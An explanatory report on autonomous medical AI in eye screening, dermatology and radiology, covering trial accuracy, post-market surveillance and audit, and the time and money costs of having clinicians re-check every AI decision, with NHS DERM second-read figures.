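# Post-market surveillance and audit of autonomous medical AI, and the cost of having clinicians re-check every case

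## What is autonomous medical AI, and what checks follow once it is in use?

Autonomous medical AI is software whose result takes effect without a clinician reading the case. A patient has a photograph or scan taken, or answers a list of questions, and the software's result determines whether the patient goes home, sees a specialist or collects a prescription. Most medical AI only marks a suspicious spot on an image or gives a score, and a doctor still looks at the case and decides.

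The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised its first autonomous diagnostic system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in which diabetes damages the retina at the back of the eye. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore, the name used in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

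Eye screening was a natural first use for autonomous AI. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and an immediate result helps. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, everyone offered the autonomous test during a diabetes visit completed their eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received a referral and some education instead.

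### One screening visit

The visit takes place where the patient already goes for diabetes care. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The operator need not be a specialist. In the trial behind the authorisation, operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training, according to the FDA's decision summary as reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

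A program on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs to the maker's server, where one algorithm checks focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view. Within seconds the operator learns whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, what is wrong, and can retake them. After repeated failures the software recommends drops to widen the pupil. A second algorithm looks for disease only after the photographs pass. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes this second algorithm as a set of separate detectors for the typical signs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient.

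If the result is "more than mild" retinopathy, the patient gets a referral to an eye specialist. If the software does not detect it, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months. If the photographs never pass the quality check, staff must retest or refer the patient, because an eye that photographs badly may have a cataract or serious retinopathy. The patient's own doctor sees the result and passes on the advice, but nobody has to read the photographs. A ruled-out case is one in which the software found no sign of this disease, but the patient may still have another. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them.

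### Degrees of autonomy

LumineticsCore is fully autonomous because both of its answers, to refer and not to refer, take effect without a clinician reviewing them. With assistive AI, a clinician considers the output before deciding. Partly autonomous AI closes some cases alone, usually the low-risk ones, and passes the rest to clinicians. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 6,904 retinal photographs. Specialists read only the images that the software had marked as positive, which for diabetic retinopathy were 7.3–8.0% of the total. With this workflow, the share of diseased images found fell from about 92% to 88%.

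How autonomous a system is depends as much on the clinic's arrangements as on the software, since the same program can run with or without a clinician reviewing its output. Some definitions are stricter, and *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, counts a system as autonomous only if its creator also assumes medical liability.

Five systems recur in what follows:

- LumineticsCore reads retinal photographs. The FDA authorises it to act alone for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and in Europe it carries a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU device law, for autonomous use.
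- DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whose GPs suspect cancer. It has a CE mark in class III, the highest-risk class.
- ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the others to radiologists. It received a CE mark for this autonomous use in 2022.
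- Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. Its US clearance is for use as an aid to a radiologist, so it is assistive there.
- Doctronic, a chatbot from a US start-up, renews prescriptions in Utah. State officials waived the legal requirements that stood in its way, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

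A system that is allowed to act alone may still be used with clinician review. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on treatments and devices, says DERM can be used either autonomously or with a clinician's second read. When it runs alone, patients whose lesions it labels benign leave the urgent cancer pathway, and an NHS dermatologist reviews the others remotely. Doctronic started with doctors reviewing its prescription renewals. They were still reviewing every one in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to end that review soon.

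Eye screening is still the established use of autonomous medical AI in late 2026. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three products with FDA clearance: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. But use has been modest. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI-based eye screening between 2019 and 2023.

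For newer systems built on generative AI, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper outlines two scales for grading a device. The first runs from purely informational output to fully autonomous action. The second covers the consequences if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

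### What the 2018 trial measured

Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. They recruited some for poor blood-sugar control so that enough participants would have retinopathy. After each participant's IDx-DR visit, a professional photographer who did not know the result took wider, stereoscopic photographs through dilated pupils and scanned the retina's layers. Three expert readers at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images by majority vote. Their verdict served as the reference standard, the best available answer on whether disease was present. Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a verdict and a result from the software.

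Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198, or 87.2% after a correction for selective recruitment. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test rules out. IDx-DR ruled out 556 of 621, or 90.7% after the same correction. Both results exceeded the minimums set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%. None of the 25 people it missed were among the 16 with the most advanced form of the disease. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading scale.

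Sensitivity and specificity describe the test. How often a ruled-out patient really is free of disease, the negative predictive value, depends also on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease in the first place. The trial's was about 24%. Ordinary screening finds far less. Dow, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, followed a programme at clinics affiliated with Stanford University, where retina specialists reading photographs had diagnosed more than mild disease in about 5% of visits. Here is what the trial's accuracy would mean for 10,000 patients at that prevalence, if every photograph were readable:

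| | Flagged | Ruled out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease present | 436 | 64 | 500 |
| Disease absent | 883 | 8,617 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,319 | 8,681 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,681 ruled-out patients, 8,617 are healthy, a negative predictive value of 99.3%. A program that ruled out everyone without examining any photographs would still reach 95%. In the trial, the same software, performing equally well, had a value of only 95.7% because more of the participants were ill. At a prevalence of 1%, a much worse program that missed half of all disease would reach 99.4%. When disease is rare, nearly every ruled-out patient is healthy whatever the software does, so sensitivity or the number of missed cases is a better measure of its performance.

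In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024), two specialists checked 1,141 patients whom IDx-DR had screened at an eye hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. All 795 patients ruled out by the software were free of retinopathy, and the study concludes that clinicians can fully trust a negative result. But the hospital admitted patients to AI screening only after a full examination had found no retinopathy. Only four of the 1,141 turned out to have moderate disease, the stage at which the US version of the software should refer patients, and four cases are too few to establish sensitivity at that stage. The study is better evidence on mild disease, which the software missed in none of the 123 patients who had it.

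### Photographs the software cannot read

The table assumes that every photograph is readable. This was nearly true in the trial, where 96.1% of participants with a reference grading got a result, about a quarter of them only after pupil-widening drops. It has been much less true since. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 patients tested at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not obtain an image from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, so little more than six in ten received a diagnosis. Some of these failures were due to the study's rules, which allowed no drops and no new photographs after the software had rejected a set. At Stanford, where assistants could repeat the photographs up to four times but also used no drops, the software gave no result in 446 of 1,222 visits. At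 the Lausanne hospital, it gave no result for 209 of 1,350 patients.

Patients with unreadable photographs differ from the rest. In Germany they were older, with smaller pupils and worse eyesight than those who received a diagnosis, and in the 2018 trial ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that counted them as ruled out would send home some patients with the disease. If it refers them, as the FDA labelling allows, then at Stanford's rate of unreadable photographs more than 3,600 of the table's 10,000 patients would go to an eye specialist before the software had found any disease. A specialist can often settle such cases from the photographs alone. When Stanford's specialists read the rejected images, the share of visits with a usable reading rose from 63.5% to 95.6%.

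### Surveillance, monitoring and audit

The 2018 trial tested one locked version of the software on one camera model with newly trained staff. Other clinics have different patients and habits. Three kinds of check, which people often treat as one, are meant to show how the system performs there.

Post-market surveillance is the maker's legal duty to collect complaints, reports of harm and performance data on the product as a whole, from wherever it is in use, and to act on what it learns. Monitoring is done by staff at the clinic, hospital or screening programme, sometimes with the maker's help. They continuously track the system's inputs, its outputs and patients' outcomes, including how many photographs fail, what share of patients the software flags and what the specialists then find. In an audit, clinicians re-read a chosen fraction of cases, including ruled-out cases that no one has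 looked at, to estimate how often the software was wrong.

Stanford's programme used both monitoring and re-reading. Monitoring showed that, among visits with readable photographs, the share flagged for more than mild disease rose from 5.6% under human readers to 19.0% under the software, beginning in the first month. Monitoring could not show whether the software was finding disease that people had overlooked or raising false alarms. So specialists re-read the photographs from 199 visits, 77 of them drawn at random, and compared the results with in-person examinations where patients had had them. Both explanations were partly true. The software was more sensitive than the specialists, but its specificity was only 60.3%. This figure probably understates the true specificity, because flagged patients had more reason to come in for the examination. Monitoring alone was enough to identify a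 simpler problem, unreadable photographs. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of visits with readable photographs rose from 62.3% to 71.2% after staff training and regular reports on camera use.

The FDA's conditions for IDx-DR cover software testing, operator training, labelling and a protocol for judging later changes to the device. None requires anyone to re-read a share of the cases. Checks after approval may soon matter more. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

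An alternative is full review, in which a clinician re-checks every case the AI has decided. For the cases in the table, that means reading 8,681 sets of photographs to find at most 64 misses, about one in every 136, and the clinician would find them only by detecting disease that the software did not. At Stanford, specialists reading the photographs detected 69.5% of the disease found by in-person examination, compared with 95.5% for the software, though both figures are based on small numbers of patients. The software missed one diseased patient, whose bleeding lay outside the area the camera captured. The specialists who read the same photographs also found nothing to refer. Full review would therefore have missed this patient too, and would have taken up the specialists' time that automation was meant to free.

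## How much time can be saved if a clinician still reviews every case?

Full review can use up most of the time that an autonomous system saves, and sometimes the work takes longer than it did before. A short formula gives the conditions. Suppose a clinician working without AI needs *h* minutes per case. With AI, someone spends *a* minutes operating the software, and a clinician then reviews a share *r* of the cases at *v* minutes each. In a share *o* of those reviews the clinician overrides the AI, which means reversing its decision, and each override causes *d* extra minutes of work, such as calling the patient back or arranging another test. The time saved per case is

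saving = h − (a + r·v + r·o·d)

This example uses the hypothetical values h = 5, a = 0.5, v = 3, o = 0.1 and d = 10.

| Share of cases reviewed | Minutes per case with AI | Minutes saved per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (full review) | 4.5 | 0.5 (10%) |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 (50%) |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.1 (82%) |
| None | 0.5 | 4.5 (90%) |

The time saved depends mostly on the share of cases that clinicians review. Review adds an average of 4 minutes per case, 3 for the review itself and 1 for occasional overrides, so reviewing a 10% sample instead of every case saves another 3.6 minutes per case. Better software cannot save as much. Under full review, even an AI that clinicians never had to override would still take half a minute to operate and 3 minutes to review, a saving of 30%.

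*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same ceiling for any AI-assisted work. However good the AI is, the job can go at most h/(a + v) times faster, which is 1.43 times in the example. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. The underlying paper, *GDPval* (2025), also gives estimates that add the time an expert needs to assess the model's work. With that time included, Lijo calculates a ceiling of 3.6 times for GPT-5. When experts also redo the work that failed, the tasks go only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster.

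Full review takes more time than having no AI when v + o·d exceeds h − a, which is 4.5 minutes here. The 0.5-minute saving disappears if review takes 3.5 minutes instead of 3, or if clinicians override 15% of cases instead of 10%. Of the four inputs that come with the AI, review time affects the saving most. A 10% increase in v reduces the saving by 0.3 minutes, while the same increase in o or d reduces it by 0.1. If reviewing a case takes the full 5 minutes the clinician would need without the AI, full review brings the total to 6.5 minutes, and the AI saves time only when clinicians review fewer than three-quarters of the cases.

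The formula counts every minute equally, although an assistant may operate the software and a specialist's time costs more. It also covers only the cases that the AI decides. A flagged patient still needs the clinician's 5 minutes, so if the AI flags 13% of patients, as in the eye-screening example, the most a clinic can save per patient drops from 4.5 minutes to about 3.8. In the same example, reviewing the 8,681 ruled-out patients at 3 minutes each would take 434 hours, or nearly seven hours for each of the 64 cases the AI missed.

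### Why a review takes nearly as long as the original work

Clinicians spend part of their time on a case judging the evidence and the rest gathering it and writing up the result. Software can take over the gathering and writing, but a reviewer who has to answer for the result must still judge the evidence, because nobody can confirm that a retina is healthy without looking at it. An all-clear is particularly slow to check because the reviewer has to search the whole image, just as they would without AI, whereas a mark on a suspicious spot shows them where to look. In eye screening, an assistant already takes the photographs, so judging them is most of the specialist's work, and v is close to h.

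Reviewers also have a legal reason to check each result carefully. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) points out that a clinician who reviews an autonomous system's result may become liable for it.

Written reports have the same problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, found no safety-critical errors and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, but they did not report saving significant time. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox": physicians cannot delegate responsibility for the report, so they have to verify all of it, including the parts they don't change. The study was small and relied on the physicians' impressions of time saved.

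Review time also depends partly on how long the reviewer chooses to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having overlooked an error shrinks exponentially with time. The reviewer should stop when the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. Under this model, the best review time falls with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. If an error takes one minute to find on average, a tenfold drop in the error rate shortens the ideal review by 2.3 minutes, whether the drop is from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. But a reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will also finish sooner, and will miss more errors. Short review times in a study therefore don't show whether the AI was accurate or the reviewer trusted it too much.

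### Drafted replies and chatbot consultations

Some of the most careful timings of review come from software that drafts replies to patients' messages for a doctor to edit and send. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied an early installation at UC San Diego Health. Of 52 volunteer physicians, 25 received drafts immediately and 27 three weeks later, and 70 colleagues without drafts served as a comparison. In access logs for 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they started to reply. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and their replies were 17.9% longer. The researchers had planned the study to detect a 20% reduction in the time spent answering.

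A later Dutch study found a similar trade-off. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a university hospital. When clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft, their median writing time was 74 seconds, against 88 for replies they wrote from scratch. But they took 53 seconds before they began to write, against 34, and the median total was almost the same, at 153 seconds against 157. In more than half of the replies that started from a draft, clinicians discarded nearly all of it, and these replies took a median of 171 seconds. Clinicians decided message by message whether to use a draft, so one group may have had easier messages.

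*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The studies, published between 2023 and 2025, tested models that are now old. Drafts from current models would probably need less editing, but the doctor would still have to read both the message and the draft.

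More time can be saved in consultations, because doctors spend so much of them asking questions and waiting for answers. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that interviews patients without giving them a diagnosis or advice. After the interview, it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, this oversight took about 40% less of the physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

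The review therefore took about 60% as long as the unaided work. This is the same ratio as in the worked example, but here the review time includes the edits. It excludes later work on the 6.7% of cases in which the physician did not approve the message. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall from 40% to about a third.

This saving is real, but its size is uncertain. The figure comes from comparing two separate studies, and typed consultations are slow, so the saving would probably be smaller compared with spoken ones. It could also be larger, because the physicians had no special training in the task and shorter notes might have speeded them up. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing cases in which a nurse practitioner, a physician assistant or an early-career doctor had done the interview, and Vedadi and colleagues attribute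 this to the chatbot's longer notes. On average, physicians thought that 40% of the sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically.

Closer supervision takes more physician time. Vedadi and colleagues report that Alan, a telehealth company, assigns each conversation with its chatbot Mo to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and review the whole transcript afterwards. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes even closer supervision of AMIE, which was tested on urgent care visits by real patients at a primary care clinic. A dedicated safety physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The conversations triggered no safety alerts, but each one occupied a physician from start to finish, which left no physician time to save. Such close supervision may be reasonable for a first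 trial in a clinic.

### Where review did save time

The largest saving comes from chest X-rays. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported on 1,054 X-rays in the usual way. Four weeks later, they reported on the same films with software that sorted them by urgency and drafted a report from its findings. The median time from opening a film to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for films in the normal category.

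The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases, but disagreeing took little time because they could reject a finding on screen and the software left it out of the report. In the formula's terms, o was high and d was close to zero. Much of the gain probably came from having less to write. Some may also have come from the study's design, since the AI session always came second and a different computer system recorded the times. The study did not test whether the faster reports were as accurate.

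Review seems to be quickest for normal images. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña et al., 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that the efficiency gains were concentrated in these images. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in Germany spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. However, the study could not time the comparison group, which worked without AI, and normal mammograms may be quicker to read with or without a tag.

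Results for other scans vary widely. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists one study in which AI support cut radiologists' reporting time from 170 to 66 seconds, another in which it made almost no difference (157 and 150 seconds), and a third in which it lengthened the work from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Diagnostic speed stayed the same. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, but the total number of scans rose by only 16%, which suggests that fewer radiologists were sharing the work. A hospital can arrange that without AI. Radiologists also overrode the AI less often over time, rejecting 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the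 second year.

### The ceiling in double-read breast screening

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. AI can replace one of these readings, but if a person must still read every mammogram, the number of human readings can fall by half at most. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, came close to this limit, with a workload reduction of almost half (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*). Where only one clinician reads each case, as in eye screening, that reading has to stay, so any saving must come from faster reading.

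Half of the readings take up much less than half of a radiologist's working time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated the share for Norway's national breast screening programme, which invites women aged 50–69 every two years. They collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres, which together had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions, and took the number of examinations in 2024 and the logged reading times from the screening database. They excluded readings of more than 10 minutes as probable interruptions, which left a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds. For their calculation they cautiously assumed one minute per reading and a working year of 180 seven-hour days.

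At two minutes each, the year's 247,122 examinations come to 1,177 working days, or 6.5 person-years. The other screening work takes longer than the reading:

| Task | Time assumed | Person-years in 2024 | Share of radiologists' total work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading every mammogram | 1 minute for each of 2 radiologists | 6.5 | 9% |
| Consensus meetings (7.2% of examinations) | 5 minutes for 2.5 radiologists on average | 2.9 | 4% |
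| Assessing recalled women (3.2%) | 60 minutes for 1 radiologist | 6.2 | 9% |

Replacing one of the two readers with AI cuts reading from 6.5 person-years to 3.3, or from 9% of the radiologists' work to 4.5%. The saving is about a fifth of one radiologist's post at each of the 16 centres. It may be smaller, since the assumed reading time of one minute is longer than the measured times. Hovda and colleagues consider this the largest reduction AI can offer under current European guidelines on double reading and the EU AI Act, which they understand to require that people oversee AI decisions in health care.

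A rise in recalls could cancel even this saving. Replacing a reader saves one minute per examination and a recall takes 60 minutes, so the gain disappears with one additional recall for every 60 examinations, which would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.8%. At 5.5%, one of the study's scenarios, the extra assessments take 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 saved. Hovda and colleagues cite prospective trials that found no increase in recalls or a modest one, so a loss on this scale is unlikely. They suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers.

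### Paying for both the AI and the clinician

The AI's fee comes on top of the clinician's pay unless the clinician does less work. On reading costs alone, AI saves money only if the readings it removes cost more than its fee.

Lyth and colleagues modelled the costs of AI-assisted mammography screening in Sweden. At Linköping University Hospital, a radiologist reads about 29 examinations an hour, so one reading costs €2.70. The AI costs €1.90 per examination, so it has to remove at least 0.7 human readings per examination to cover its fee. The model follows 1,000 women from age 40 to 74, with two radiologists reading only the 30% of mammograms that Transpara scores as riskiest and one radiologist reading the rest. Over 16,970 examinations, this removes 11,810 readings, almost exactly 0.7 per examination. After discounting of future costs, the fewer readings save €20,703 and the AI licence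 costs €20,840. AI still saves €59,320 overall in the model, but that saving comes from treating cancers at an earlier stage.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) compares three ways of using AI with the UK's current system of two human readers. Adding AI while keeping both readers costs £73 more per woman over her lifetime. Replacing one reader with AI saves £31, and replacing both saves £160. The women's health improves very slightly in all three cases.

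The UK savings depend heavily on the price of a human reading. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11, roughly ten times the Swedish figure. Their estimate accounts for staff mix, workload and the settling of disagreements, but at the Norwegian pace of a minute or less per reading, it would equal about £1,500 an hour. The AI costs £5.91 per examination, including IT and oversight, so if a human reading cost closer to the Swedish figure, replacing one reader might save nothing on reading costs. The extra cost of keeping both readers does not depend on this price, because the programme pays for the AI on top of the same two readings as before.

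Outside breast screening, there is usually no second reader for the AI to replace. Saenz and colleagues describe how Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for the autonomous eye examination under its own billing code, but a clinic that also has a specialist re-read every photograph must pay for the specialist's time too. NHS skin clinics likewise have to pay for a dermatologist's time if they want a second read of the lesions that DERM has labelled benign.

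## What did the second read cost and catch in NHS skin cancer referrals?

NHS skin clinics are one of the few places where anyone has measured both the costs and the results of full review. An independent team recorded how often dermatologists overrode DERM when they re-read the cases it had ruled out, what they found, and what the service cost. The figures for DERM without this review come from economic models.

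### The pathway with and without a second read

A patient whose GP suspects skin cancer goes to an imaging clinic, where a healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM labels the lesion as a cancer, a pre-cancer, an unusual mole or benign, choosing the most serious label that fits. The three main cancers it looks for are melanoma, which is the most dangerous; squamous cell carcinoma, which can also spread; and basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads.

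Cases that DERM flags go to an NHS dermatologist. When DERM runs alone, patients it rules out get a letter advising them to watch the lesion and see their GP if it changes. With a second read, a dermatologist, often one paid by Skin Analytics, looks at the photographs first. If the dermatologist agrees with DERM, the patient leaves the pathway; otherwise, the case goes to a hospital dermatologist.

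NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) lists DERM's price as £30 per referral, plus £17 if the company's dermatologist does a second read. In the company's data, about a quarter of cases went to a dermatologist without an AI result because the lesion was unsuitable (for example, on the palms or under hair), the photograph was too poor or the technology failed.

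### What the second readers changed

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned Unity Insights and the University of Surrey to evaluate DERM at four sites between February 2022 and April 2023. Hospital services in London (4,010 patients), Bristol (2,868) and Surrey (2,234) used DERM after an urgent GP referral, and a community hub in Birmingham (537) used it before patients reached the hospital. The team analysed DERM's accuracy, surveyed 478 patients, interviewed 21 patients and 18 staff, reviewed how the company developed the algorithm, and built three economic models.

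The second read's results come from NIHR ARC KSS's summary, *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, and the denominators come from NICE's committee slides, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024). DERM assessed 4,639 cases and recommended discharge for 45.5% of them, or about 2,111. The right-hand column below applies the same rates to 10,000 urgent referrals, using the assumption in the company's economic model that DERM can assess 81% of patients.

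| | In the evaluation | Per 10,000 urgent referrals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases DERM assessed | 4,639 | 8,100 |
| Cases DERM ruled out, all re-read | 2,111 | 3,690 |
| Second readers' overrides | 754 | 1,320 |
| Overrides that hospital dermatologists then discharged | 307 | 540 |
| Overrides that stayed under hospital care | 447 | 780 |
| Cancers among the overrides | 7 | 12 |

The second readers found about one cancer for every 300 cases they re-read. Because this estimate is based on only seven cancers, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 150 to one in 750. Most of the seven were low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

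DERM may have missed more than these seven. The team found no sign that second readers had wrongly discharged anyone, but it looked only for patients who returned within six months, which is a short time for a slow-growing cancer. The academic group that assessed the evidence for NICE used data from another site, Leicester, to estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Second readers would then catch about three of every five cancers that DERM misses.

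Second readers also override many correct discharges. In the evaluation there were 108 overrides for each cancer found, and hospital dermatologists discharged 41% of the overridden cases after their own review. In Leicester, second readers overrode 29% of DERM's benign labels, and hospital dermatologists confirmed 76% of those lesions as benign. At sites in Birmingham and West Suffolk, second readers overrode 40% and 49% of proposed discharges, and hospital dermatologists found no cancer in the overridden cases. This caution is understandable, because second readers see only photographs and would be blamed for a missed melanoma but not for an unnecessary appointment.

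The misses look more serious in a larger set of company figures, also in NICE's slides. Among 11,372 cases that a recent version of DERM had ruled out and that had a final diagnosis, 101 were cancers, or one in 113. Of these, 33 were melanomas, 16 were squamous cell carcinomas, five were other serious cancers and 47 were basal cell carcinomas. The true rate is probably lower, because the figures leave out patients without a final diagnosis, many of whom never needed a biopsy. But more than half of these misses were cancers that can spread, so the misses in the evaluation may have been milder only by chance.

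### What the second read cost

The evaluation's cost-benefit model put a money value on savings such as dermatologists' time. In hospitals, DERM returned £1.7 for every £1 spent with a second read, and a modelled £2.0 without one. In the Birmingham hub, removing the second read lowered the return from £1.1 to £1.0.

The Birmingham result is surprising, because dropping a review that costs money and mostly sends healthy people to hospital should raise the return. The published summary contains no explanation. Rounding may account for most of the fall, since the unrounded figures could be as close as 1.05 and 1.04. The hub also had few patients, which may have affected the result. But in the team's cost-utility model, which measures health as well as money, dropping the second read led to slightly lower costs and slightly better health at all four sites, including Birmingham.

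Neither model is a firm basis for a decision. The team could not get detailed data on each site's performance before DERM. Its comparison figures for ordinary teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess photographs without AI, came mainly from the best services. On those figures, ordinary teledermatology would return £2.5 per £1, more than DERM with or without a second read, though the team thought this return was probably inflated. The cost-utility results were broadly inconclusive. DERM appeared costlier and worse for health in London and Bristol, but cheaper and better for health in Surrey and Birmingham. The team also had little data on the harm from missed cancers, which a second read is meant to prevent.

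The company's cost model, which NICE's committee examined, puts the average cost of the pathway at £118 per patient without a second read and £172 with one. The second reader's fee is only £17, so most of the £54 difference must come from the appointments and biopsies that follow overrides.

However, the model assumes that second readers are more cautious than they were in the evaluation. In the model, the second read cuts the share of patients discharged from 36.9% to 15.7%, which means overriding more than half of DERM's discharges. At the evaluation's override rate, the share would fall only to about 24%.

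Even with this exaggerated cost, the company's model gives some support for keeping the second read. Over a patient's lifetime, the second read adds £21 to the cost and brings a tiny gain in health, which works out at £24,655 per quality-adjusted life year (the equivalent of one year in full health). NICE has traditionally considered £20,000 to £30,000 acceptable. NICE's assessors doubted that the accuracy data were good enough for a model of this kind, so the figure is only a rough guide.

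The consultancy Edge Health found that DERM with a second read in Leicester returned £1.05 for every £1 spent. In its scenarios for a future service, the return rose to up to £1.88, but Skin Analytics attributes this improvement to more efficient imaging clinics as well as to removing the second read.

### Would the dermatologists' time find more cancers elsewhere?

The review found seven cancers, and at £17 per case, each one cost about £5,100 in fees. Hospitals also keep about 64 patients under their care for each cancer found, though some of those patients may have other conditions that need attention. The review reassured patients and staff, and some staff did not want to lose it. In the survey, 85% of patients rated the service good or very good, but most had been told that a dermatologist would also look at their photographs, so the rating is weak evidence of how they would feel about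 DERM alone.

NHS England took the opposing view in its comments on NICE's draft guidance. It argued that dermatologists are too scarce to spend their time confirming benign lesions, and that only automated AI can really reduce the work of first assessments. A 2021 review found 508 full-time-equivalent consultants in post and 159 vacancies. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper Edge Health wrote for NHS England, reports that the average wait for routine dermatology treatment rose from seven weeks in 2016 to 17 in 2024. NICE puts the backlog of routine appointments at 441,000, and in 2023/24 about 120,000 people with urgent referrals waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out.

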